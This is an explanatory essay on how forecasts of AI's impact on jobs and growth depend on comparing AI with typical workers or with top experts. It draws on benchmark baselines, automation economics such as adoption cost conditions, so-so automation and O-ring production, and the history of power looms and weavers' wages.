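# Typical-worker and top-expert thresholds in forecasts of AI's impact

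## What forecasters mean by median-human and top-human AI

Forecasters often predict AI's effects on jobs, economic growth and the balance of power between states by comparing AI with people. Some ask when AI will match an ordinary person, the "median human". Others ask when it will surpass the best expert, the "top human". The two dates can be years apart, so it matters which better predicts displacement (people losing work to machines through layoffs, lower pay or jobs that employers never create), faster growth, or a strategic advantage for one country or company.

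At the low end of the range, a chatbot writes a description of a garden chair for an online shop, which uses it although a good copywriter would have done better. Somebody may lose an hour's pay as a result. At the high end is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) counts more than 160 years of failed attempts to prove it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day with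 several proof-checkers.

### Which median?

The median human is the person in the middle of a group, so the phrase is meaningful only if forecasters specify the group. For questions about employment, the natural group is the people paid to do the job, and the median person in that group is the "typical worker".

Translation shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. The median adult in the world cannot translate a German contract into Japanese, so almost any working translation software does better. Professional translators are a much higher standard. *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024) compared translations by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with those of junior, mid-level and senior translators, using professionals hired as judges. GPT-4 made about as many total errors as the junior and mid-level translators, and considerably more than the senior ones.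 Its translations were therefore far better than the median adult could produce, near the middle of the professional range, and worse than those of experienced translators.

Machine translation has improved since then. Evaluators of translation software use human "reference" translations as an answer key, and *REBEAL* (2026) reports that these are no longer the best translations of their texts, a change that automatic scoring misses. This finding concerns the professionals who write reference translations, so it does not settle how AI compares with the best living literary translator.

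Human scores on exams also depend on who takes them. In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected human scores on tests that AI developers commonly use. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, online crowd workers got 34.5% and experts an estimated 89.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, people with or studying for doctorates in the relevant field got 81.2% in one sample and 69.7% in another, while people with similar training in other fields got 21.9%. A model that scored 75% on GPQA Diamond would therefore have beaten one sample of experts but not the other. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found common shortcomings in how researchers had produced them.

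Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI as broadly capable as a person, disagree about the group too. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, go furthest and take the whole population of the world. If a fraction *p* of humanity would answer a question correctly, they give the question the difficulty level

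*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*).

With *B* = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. They estimate *B* separately for each ability. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so they start from school tests and similar data and have a language model estimate how everyone else would have done, allowing for age, schooling and forgetting. Their checks on groups with known scores came out well, but the human scale still depends partly on how accurately a language model can estimate human performance.

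### How high is the top?

"Top human", taken strictly, means the best expert, or the best handful of experts, at a given task. This threshold is unusually clear in chess, because players have ratings. *Superhuman isn't well specified* puts the average serious player at about 1500, the best human at 2837 and the best programs near 3700. The threshold is less clear in radiology. CheXNet, a 2017 system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays, outperformed three of the four radiologists in its study, and the claim that it was better than "about 75%" of radiologists is based on those four people. It was also better than 99% of humanity, since fewer than 1% of people are radiologists.

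Many forecasters use percentiles instead of looking for the single best person. The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed five levels of performance above "no AI".

| Level | Bar | Single-purpose systems placed there in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
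| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold at protein structure, Stockfish at chess |

From level 2 upwards, Morris and colleagues compare AI systems only with "skilled adults", meaning people who have the skill in question. For example, they compare a system's English prose with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues also use a 99th percentile, but of a general sample.

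The difference is large for rare skills. Suppose one adult in a thousand can interpret a chest X-ray professionally. The person at the 99th percentile of all adults then cannot do it, and a system that matched this person would be useless in a hospital. Matching the median radiologist is much harder. Burnell and colleagues largely avoid this problem by scoring broad faculties, such as memory and reasoning, which everybody has to some degree. But the 99th percentile is still far below the best person alive, since thousands of adults in a city of half a million would reach it. Burnell and colleagues also mention a stricter test, matching the highest scorer in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

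### One result, two headlines

The same finding can look good or bad for people depending on whether AI is compared with typical humans or top humans. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing that machines had written some of them. The chatbots averaged 2.91 and the people 2.47. When only the best idea in each attempt was counted, the chatbots averaged 3.61 and the people 3.18.

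The title refers to the best human ideas, which matched or exceeded those of the chatbots, but even that result depends on the measure. Averaged over the four objects, the top person narrowly beat the top chatbot session on a computed score for originality (1.06 to 1.04) but lost on the raters' scores (4.25 to 4.63). The "best humans" were the best of 256 online recruits whom the researchers paid £2 each for about 13 minutes, not people with a record of invention.

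Five months later, the same journal published a similar comparison by Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*. They tested 151 people and GPT-4 on three tasks and found GPT-4 more original and more elaborate than the average participant. Read alone, the two titles give opposite impressions of whether AI has surpassed human creativity. The word "still" in the first title makes sense only to readers who already expect AI to outperform ordinary people. Martin Monperrus has since suggested measuring people against AI instead, calling a task "AI-competitive" if people can still equal the best AI.

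Later work narrowed the disagreement but did not remove it. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated the 2023 experiment, then changed the instructions and the time limit, which the researchers thought had put people at a disadvantage. The chatbots still scored higher on average but no longer had a statistically significant lead on best ideas. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) compared models with 100,000 people on a task of listing ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. Several models released by June 2025 beat the human average, but none beat the average of the more creative half of people.

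A model can score above the median and still fall short of the average of the top half, which is near the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. GPT-4 did this on the setting that made its word choice most random, where it outscored 72% of the people.

### Tasks, jobs and uneven ability

The comparisons so far cover one skill at a time, but a job is a bundle of tasks, each a unit of work. Besides translating, a translator asks about ambiguous clauses, keeps a client's terminology consistent and judges when a text needs a lawyer.

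Human abilities tend to come in a predictable order. A person who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about everyday life. AI models often reverse this order, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found when it tried to put people and models on one scale. When the lab included all 38 tests, the "average human" ranked above the domain experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which the scale rated as difficult because they are hard for AI, while the experts had mostly taken science exams. The lab got a sensible ranking only after it removed eight tests, and it suspects that missing data was partly to blame.

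*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes the unevenness in more detail. Language, factual memory and social cognition were among the strongest abilities of the systems in that study, while planning actions and keeping track of objects out of sight were among the weakest. The profile also changes over time. In September 2023, three years before the Riemann proof, Morris and colleagues listed mathematics among the tasks at which chatbots were still "Emerging", or about as good as an unskilled person.

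A system with such a profile has no single percentile, because its rank depends on how one combines its results across tasks. For example, a system might outperform 99% of workers on nine of a job's ten tasks but only 5% on the tenth.

- The average is 89.6%, which looks nearly expert.
- Morris and colleagues ask for a given level on "most" tasks, probably a very high share of them. The system reaches the 99th percentile on nine in ten.
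- Burnell and colleagues draw up a profile of ten faculties, and count a score below the human median on any one of them as a significant weakness. Applied to tasks, their rule would flag this system at once.

An employer who wants to hand over the whole job can't do so because of the 5%, but one who can keep a person for the tenth task may be able to do without most of the other workers. Breadth therefore needs as much care as depth, but the 2023 scale had only two levels of breadth, "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scale for this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality.

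### Three positions

Some forecasters think economic effects begin when AI matches the typical worker. An employer compares a machine with the person who would otherwise do the work, and that person is seldom the best in the world. A machine that is good enough for buyers can therefore take over a great deal of work, even if skilled people do it better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

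AI has passed several such thresholds on tests while most of the people concerned kept their jobs, which is awkward for this position. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, AI passed average humans on technical and scientific tests in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. One reader objected that all three groups were plainly still employable. The lab replied that its scores cover closed-ended questions and do not show that a model can replace an expert at work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) cited findings, as of April, that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. A defender can fairly answer that AI had matched the typical worker's exam score but not yet the typical worker's output. In that case, exam scores cannot show when AI reaches the threshold.

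Others expect the largest effects only from AI that surpasses the best experts. Their case is strongest where one result serves everyone. A theorem, for example, needs proving only once, and more mathematicians of ordinary ability may never prove it. Product descriptions are different because every shop needs its own, so the output of many ordinary writers adds up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was describing this sort of system when he said, as quoted by MIT FutureTech, that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027. Surveys of AI researchers use a similarly demanding threshold, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasters of automated AI research use another such threshold, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top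 human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Weaker AI systems may speed up a laboratory long before any system outdoes its best scientist, by taking over coding, literature searches and routine experiments. The size of the speedup depends on how much the steps still done by humans slow down the rest of the work.

In a position paper, Morris and colleagues thought that general AI at the 50th percentile might bring rapid social change. They associated the 90th percentile with job displacement and expected the most extreme risks at the 99th and beyond. They also wrote that the first nation with superintelligence might gain a substantial military advantage. They did not base these judgements on measurements.

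A third group rejects comparison with humans and looks instead at whether a system can do the specific thing that produces the effect, such as accelerating AI research or carrying out a cyberattack unaided. The lack of a human ability is reassuring only if the effect depends on that ability, and machines often succeed by other means. Chess programs overtook grandmasters through sheer search, probably while the grandmasters still had the better feel for a position. Go programs strong enough to beat champions had blind spots that far weaker players later exploited. A machine's lead over people also doesn't show how good the machine is in absolute terms. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* asks whether Stockfish would easily beat Magnus Carlsen because computers are good at chess or because people are bad at it.

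The term "human-level" also doesn't specify how much the AI costs to run. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles on which crowd workers averaged about 64%, but *Superhuman isn't well specified* puts its cost at roughly $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $5 for a person.

This third position is more convincing for cyberattacks than for employment, because employers compare machines with people when deciding whether to hire, whether or not that comparison is a good measure of intelligence. Romero and colleagues strongly criticize careless claims of "human level", but they still consider human references critical for working out when AI can automate what people do.

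The three positions differ on when AI's effects should appear. If the first is right, hiring and pay in an occupation should weaken soon after affordable machines match its typical worker, even while its best people remain well ahead. The second implies that growth and the strategic balance will change little until machines surpass those best people. If the third is right, the timing should vary by field, with some effects appearing before machines match the median worker and others not appearing even after machines have surpassed everyone.

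## When a cheaper but worse machine replaces a worker

An employer can gain by replacing a person with a machine that does the work worse. Suppose an online shop pays a copywriter $40 for a product description. A language model writes one for $1, and an employee spends $5 worth of time checking it. If the text is unusable, the copywriter writes a new one for the usual $40.

Let *c*<sub>h</sub> be the cost of the person, *c*<sub>m</sub> the price of the machine, *v* the cost of checking and *s* the probability that the machine's output is usable. The shop always pays for the machine and the check, but it pays the copywriter only when the machine fails. Its average cost is therefore

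*c*<sub>m</sub> + *v* + (1 − *s*)*c*<sub>h</sub>,

which is below *c*<sub>h</sub> when

*s* > (*c*<sub>m</sub> + *v*) / *c*<sub>h</sub>.

In this example the break-even success rate is 6/40, or 15%. A machine that succeeds 60% of the time brings the average cost down to $22.

This adoption condition doesn't depend on how the machine ranks against human workers. The machine could write worse than every professional copywriter and still save the shop money. The worker affects the condition mainly through the price they charge. If the machine were replacing a specialist who charges $200, a 3% success rate would be enough if each check still cost $5, although checking specialist work usually takes another specialist.

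*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), applied the same formula to office work. A professional's work on the test tasks cost $361 on average, and reviewing a machine's version cost $86. Running the machine cost almost nothing, so the break-even success rate was about 24%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have raised costs by about a tenth, while o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have lowered them slightly. The machine succeeded only when graders preferred its work to the professional's, so a buyer content with adequate work would accept more of it.

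The shop could also run the machine again after a failure instead of calling the copywriter. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) assumes that workers do this until the output is right. At a success rate of *s*, that takes 1/*s* attempts on average, so the cost at 60% success is $10 rather than $22. The break-even rate is still 15%, because each attempt costs $6 and has a probability *s* of saving $40. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and retrying is useless if the machine fails the same way every time.

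### Hidden errors and the cost of checking

Buyers often accept a machine's version but would pay more for a person's, as they did for better grades of cloth. If the person's version is worth *d* more to the buyer, the break-even rate rises to (*c*<sub>m</sub> + *v*) / (*c*<sub>h</sub> − *d*). When *d* is $10, the break-even rate is 20%.

Errors that the check misses can matter much more. Suppose the machine's rate of such errors is 3 percentage points higher than the copywriter's, and each error costs the shop $1,000. That adds $30 to the machine's average cost, raising it to $52, and the copywriter is cheaper again. The machine would now have to produce usable text 90% of the time to break even.

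Each row of this table changes one thing about the original example.

| Change | Average cost at 60% success | Break-even success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $22 | 15% |
| The shop retries until the machine succeeds | $10 | 15% |
| Buyers value the machine's version $10 less | $28 | 20% |
| Checking costs $25 instead of $5 | $42 | 65% |
| The machine costs $30 instead of $1 | $51 | 87.5% |
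| 3% more hidden errors, at $1,000 each | $52 | 90% |

A machine can therefore be good enough to write about garden chairs but too risky to write medicine leaflets, even if it ranks the same among human writers at both tasks.

Lower AI prices make it easier to replace a worker only where price is the obstacle. Barak (2025), in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold or more each year. Cutting the machine's price from $30 to $3 would lower the break-even rate from 87.5% to 20%, but cutting it from $1 to 10 cents would lower the rate only from 15% to about 13%, because checking already makes up most of the cost.

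A task can be worth automating even when checking the machine's work is too expensive. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), firms automate a task when the machine costs less than the wage, but verification is worthwhile only if it costs less than a "verification budget", the most that anyone would pay for safety.

It also matters who loses from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. In one example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success gains the worker 8 units and the employer 14, while a failure loses them 6 and 12. Doing the task takes the worker 2 units of effort. If a worker who can't spot AI errors passes on the AI's work unchecked instead of doing the task, the worker's expected payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.1 units, but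 the employer's falls from 6.9 to 4.9. Weak machines can therefore spread through a workplace even when they don't benefit the employer. Small differences in skill at spotting errors can also cause abrupt shifts from manual work to AI use, or from checked to unchecked use.

### Several steps, one check

An employer doesn't have to check every step of a job. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the three middle steps in a chain, and the data scientist would check only the draft. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its success rate is the product of the three steps' success rates.

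Suppose each check costs $5, the AI is free, and the worker retries after every failure. If all three steps have the same success rate *s*, checking them separately costs 15/*s* on average, and a single check at the end costs 5/*s*³. At 50% success per step, separate checks are cheaper ($30 against $40). At 90%, the single check is much cheaper ($7 against $17). The two arrangements cost the same at about 58%. An improvement from 40% to 50% would leave the work organized as before, while one from 55% to 60% would remove two of the three human checks. This is why Demirer and colleagues expect some improvements in AI to have little effect and others to reorganize work abruptly.

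A chain can also include a step that people do better, because putting a person in the middle would add a check. Data on US occupations fit this. AI tends to do adjacent steps, and it does a smaller share of the work in occupations where the steps suited to it are scattered. But this evidence is indirect, because a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation.

### So-so automation

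When a machine takes over a task, the worker loses the whole payment for it, but the employer gains only the difference in cost between the worker and the machine. This gap between the worker's loss and the employer's gain is central to the economics of automation developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or to capital, such as machines and software. Automation reduces demand for labour by shifting tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, and buyers can spend the savings on more of the same product or on other things, which raises demand for labour (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have the advantage create further work (the reinstatement effect). Automation always reduces labour's share of output,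 but total demand for labour can rise or fall.

A slightly cheaper machine displaces as much work as a much cheaper one. Suppose a machine reliably does a task for which a person charged $40. If it costs $39, including the cost of checking its output, the person loses $40 of work and buyers have $1 more to spend. If it costs $4, the person loses the same $40 but buyers have $36 more. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the $39 kind "so-so" automation, meaning it is just cheap enough to replace workers but raises productivity little. They consider it a greater threat to employment and wages than brilliant automation, which creates more demand for labour elsewhere. A machine that only just meets the adoption condition is always so-so in this sense, which means displacement can begin well before much growth does.

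Some automation may make the economy poorer. Suppose a union contract gives workers $40 an hour and they could earn only $30 elsewhere. A machine that costs $35 an hour saves the employer $5, but the economy spends $35 to release labour worth $30. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) estimates that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016, but that 60–90% of this gain disappeared because firms had automated jobs that paid more than the workers could earn elsewhere. This left a net gain of 0.3–1.3%.

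The effects on the affected workers were much larger. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) compared 500 groups of US workers over the same period. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages typically fell 12% relative to other groups, and its hours per person fell 8.2%. New tasks had the opposite effect, and a 10% increase was associated with 8.5% higher relative wages and 26% more hours. Comparing groups can't show the total effect on wages, because it leaves out any gain that all groups shared. The period also ended before language models were in use.

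Barak doubts that AI could displace many people for long without raising growth. The loss of human work would have to cancel out almost exactly what AI adds to output, and that balance is unlikely to last while AI improves quickly and becomes cheaper. For example, if the cost of the $39 machine fell tenfold in a year, the machine would save $36 instead of $1. This objection is strong where computing makes up most of the $39, but weaker where most of the cost is human checking or damage from errors, which needn't fall with the price of computing.

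Growth also depends on the tasks that AI can't do. Barak uses a simplified version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones, in which people must still do a share *ρ* of the work and AI does the rest *λ* times as productively. Overall productivity then rises by a factor of

1 / (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*λ*).

If AI does 90% of the work ten times as productively, overall productivity rises by a factor of about 5. If it does half of the work, the factor can never exceed 2, however superhuman the AI is at that half. In this model, improving AI at tasks it already does well soon adds less than making it adequate at the remaining ones.

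### When the best performers matter

Adequate work is worth much less when one mistake can ruin the whole product. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the space shuttle Challenger's O-rings. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because the O-rings failed in the cold. Kremer defines a worker's skill, *q*, as the average share of the product's value that is left after the worker does a task, and multiplies the shares for all the tasks. Ten steps at 90% leave 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, of the value, while ten at 99% leave 90%. Workers who are a tenth better at each step therefore produce about two and a half times as much.

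Quantity can't make up for quality in this kind of production, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the similar example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

In the adoption condition, a hidden error can therefore cost as much as the whole product. Suppose a $40 step is part of a $10,000 product. If a machine ruins the product one percentage point more often than a person does, it adds $100 to the average cost. That is more than the step itself costs, so the firm wouldn't use the machine even if it were free. This applies only to mistakes that nobody catches in time. If workers can cheaply check and repeat each step, ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time need only about 11% more attempts than ten steps that never fail.

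Kremer also considers production in stages, where later mistakes waste more work, and finds that firms should put their most skilled workers at the end. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, would prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, while Rembrandt painted the face and hands. By the same reasoning, a firm would give a weak machine the early stages and keep its best people for the last.

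The people who remain may become more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model workers who divide a fixed amount of time among their tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the workers can do the others more carefully. Their income can rise because the qualities of the tasks multiply. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans quotes a similar remark by Dario Amodei from May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job".

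That depends on whether there is enough of the 10% to keep all the workers busy. Gans points out that if clients don't want more legal work, firms will need fewer lawyers. Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. If AI takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the rest of the job requires more expertise, so wages may rise while employment falls. The reverse may happen if AI takes over the hardest part of a job, because more people can do the rest.

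Small differences in quality also matter when one performance reaches a large audience. The economist Sherwin Rosen wanted to explain why top performers earn so much more than others who seem nearly identical to most people. His answer, as summarized in the Minneapolis Fed's *perfectly competitive superstars*, was that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent and that performers can serve many customers at once. If a million listeners would each pay ten cents more for the better of two recordings, that recording is worth $100,000 more.

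The same arithmetic applies to the copywriter. Even a perfectly reliable machine saves the shop only $34 per description. If the copywriter's version is worth one cent more per reader, 3,400 readers are enough to cancel the saving. A garden chair's description may never get that many readers, but a national advertising slogan will.

### Many adequate results or one excellent one

When the value of work is the sum of many adequate outputs, as with product descriptions, AI of ordinary quality can add a great deal through quantity alone. Barak roughly calculates that, if capital and productivity stay the same, adding 10 million AI workers to a US labour force of 160 million would raise output by about 4%, and doubling the labour force would raise it by about 50%.

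Many cheap attempts can sometimes replace talent, even in work that seems to need AI better than the best experts because its value lies in the single best result, such as a theorem or a new drug. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000.

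The method fails if *p* is zero, for example because every attempt misses the same necessary idea. It also requires an easy way to recognize success. Lean can check a formal proof automatically, but testing an idea for an experiment may take months, which is why research taste matters to forecasts of automated AI research. Whether best-result work needs a machine as capable as the top humans therefore depends partly on how hard the results are to check, as it does for copywriting.

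### Demand, prices and AI's own thresholds

Even if each product takes less human work, the number of jobs may not fall, because cheaper products may sell better. In the original example, the cost of a description falls from $40 to $22, and $21 of that still goes to people for checking and rewriting. If the shop passes on the savings and orders rise by about 90%, people earn as much in total as before. If the shop retries the machine instead of calling the copywriter, people get only about $8 per description, and orders would have to rise almost fivefold to keep their total earnings the same.

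*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) explored this objection with a search-and-matching model, in which workers and firms need time to find each other. The simulation had 300 people and 25 firms, and AI systems applied for the same jobs as people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70% of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when it cost as much as a person.

Cheaper AI displaced fewer people because it encouraged firms to expand. Firms had 312 positions when AI cost 70% of the wage and 277 when it cost the full wage. In the full-wage case, firms dismissed nobody, and AI displaced people only by taking openings they would otherwise have filled. With AI at 70% of the wage, unemployment rose by 7.2 points where sales responded weakly to lower prices, and hardly at all where they responded strongly.

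These results fit the argument about so-so automation, because expensive AI took jobs but gave firms little reason to grow. They don't show that cheaper AI is always better for workers. Fofanah tested only AI that cost 70–100% of the wage, while the copywriting machine costs 2.5% of what the person charges. The model also has fixed wages and an almost inexhaustible supply of AI applicants. Fofanah describes the parameters as stylized and offers no estimates for real labour markets.

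AI may also have thresholds that don't correspond to any human percentile. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a person. According to the figures Barak cites, GPT-5 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate reached 80% only at 26-minute tasks. A firm that could check the work cheaply could therefore give GPT-5 much longer tasks than a firm that needed reliable work the first time.

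Barak suggests that progress could speed up once AI can do tasks of a certain length. People divide large projects into pieces that one person can finish in a day, a week or a few months. AI that could do any such piece might be able to do whole projects by combining the pieces.

Barak also calculates that AI would go from doing half of an occupation's tasks to 97% in two years if the length of task it can handle doubles every six months and tasks become rarer in proportion to their length. Barak calls this assumption extremely aggressive because it ignores the adoption lag, the time between a machine becoming able to do a task and being widely used for it. Over the past 80 years, the share of tasks done by machines has grown slowly and steadily.

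## Power looms and telephone exchanges

Adopting a new technology can take longer than a working life. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but most British cotton weavers still worked by hand in 1830. Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which provided most US telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. The weavers' pay collapsed before most of the power looms arrived, while many telephone operators kept their jobs for decades after the switch could do the core of their work.

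### How a power loom worked

A hand-loom weaver worked with two sets of threads, the warp running along the cloth and the weft crossing it. The weaver raised some warp threads and lowered the others to open a gap, threw a shuttle carrying the weft through it, and pressed the new thread against the finished cloth with a comb-like reed. The weaver then raised a different set of warp threads and repeated the cycle, letting out fresh warp and winding up cloth along the way. According to *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008), the first power looms did all of this mechanically.

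Power looms still needed people to deal with interruptions. When a shuttle ran out of yarn, the weaver had to stop the loom and put in a full one, a task that stayed manual until the end of the nineteenth century. Weavers also had to step in when yarn broke, or when a shuttle got stuck in the cloth or flew out of the loom. Even so, a skilled weaver could generally tend two power looms at a time instead of one hand loom.

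Output depended on how often a loom stopped and for how long. Suppose a loom weaves *s* yards an hour while it is running. A stoppage of type *i* happens once every *R*<sub>i</sub> yards and takes *T*<sub>i</sub> hours to fix, after the loom has stood idle for *I* hours waiting for the weaver. In Bessen's model, the share of the time that the loom runs is

*u* = 1 / (1 + *s* Σ (*T*<sub>i</sub> + *I*) / *R*<sub>i</sub>).

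If a loom weaves 4 yards an hour while running, and a thread breaks once a yard and the weaver immediately spends 5 minutes mending it, the loom runs 75% of the time and produces 3 yards an hour. Doubling its speed raises output to 4.8 yards an hour. With delicate yarn that breaks three times as often, the slower loom produces 2 yards an hour and the faster one 2.7. Speed, the machine's main advantage, therefore adds much less output when the yarn is delicate.

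This helps explain why mills mechanized coarse, plain cloth first. Fine yarn is weaker, and a hand weaver could feel the tension and ease off, which an early power loom could not do. Patterned cloth required many combinations of raised warp threads, and often several shuttles with different colours, while early power looms repeated one simple sequence with one shuttle. Plain calico moved into the mills in the 1820s and 1830s, while hand weavers kept much of the fine and patterned work into the 1840s and later. Bessen's measurements come from coarse, plain American cloth, so applying the formula to fine yarn is an extrapolation.

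The machine's performance also depended on the person tending it. New power-loom weavers might keep a loom running only 20% of the time, because they took longer over each task, caused errors and noticed faults late. On the 4-yard loom, that means 0.8 yards an hour instead of 3. Lee (2011), in *James Bessen on the Great Stagnation*, quotes Bessen as saying that power looms took a couple of decades after Cartwright's invention to enter production in any substantial way. It then took a couple more, he says, before knowledge of how to maintain them, modify them and train people on them became standard.

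By 1902, an American weaver tending seven or eight looms produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour as a hand weaver had a century earlier. Bessen finds that the inventions saved only modestly more labour than capital when mills first adopted them, and that much of the later labour saving came from what weavers learned on the job. In *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, Bessen writes that mechanization removed some of the weaver's skills but made the remaining ones more valuable. The same loom was nearly four times as productive with an experienced worker as with a beginner, so there was no single date on which the power loom matched a hand weaver.

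### Weavers' pay fell first

Hand-loom weavers had at first gained from automation. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, power-assisted spinning machines had cut that to 300 hours. The cheap yarn needed weaving, and many former spinners took up the loom, which was easy to learn and cheap to set up at home. The years from about 1780 to 1800 were the weavers' golden age.

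In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) collect the surviving figures for what followed. Pay is in old pence, 12 to the shilling.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers in cotton | Weekly pay | Power looms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1788 | 108,000 | perhaps 480 | hardly any |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | hardly any |
| 1813 | 212,000 | over 120 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
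| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | 75 | at least 100,000 |

The figure of 480 pence, or 40 shillings for a four-day week, is less reliable than the later ones. Merchants paid by the piece, so earnings varied widely between weavers, and weavers petitioning Parliament had a reason to exaggerate their losses. But several independent sources also show that earnings fell. Consumer prices rose by about 10% between the early 1800s and the early to mid-1820s, on an index by the economic historian Robert Allen, so real pay fell even further. A parliamentary committee found in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income could buy an average of 281 pounds of provisions around 1800 and only 103 pounds around 1820.

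Acemoglu and Johnson link the collapse to the power loom, which spread too late to explain the early part of it. Pay had probably halved by 1806, when almost all weaving was still done by hand. In 1813 there were 2,400 power looms. Even if each had done the work of seven and a half hand looms, a ratio that the best machines reached only in the mid-1820s, they would have replaced 18,000 weavers, fewer than one in ten. The power looms in use in 1820 could have done the work of about 14,000 to 106,000 hand weavers, depending on how fast they ran.

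The growing number of weavers is a better explanation for the early decline in pay. Their number rose by 70% between 1788 and 1806 and by another 30% by 1820, while war with France disrupted the export trade. The historian E. H. Hunt, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought that mechanization forced wages down most decisively after 1820. His timing fits the number of looms better than the pay series, in which most of the decline had happened by 1820.

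Hand weavers had few alternatives. Some were unwilling to give up their independence for factory discipline, but the factories also had little room for them, with only about 11,000 weaving jobs in 1820. The law prevented workers from bargaining collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Low pay also slowed the adoption of power looms. A power loom had to cost less than the weaver it replaced, and weavers' pay fell by nearly 60% between 1806 and 1820. This is one reason 100,000 power looms could coexist with about as many hand weavers as before. Counting jobs alone would have shown no displacement for decades, because it came as lower pay.

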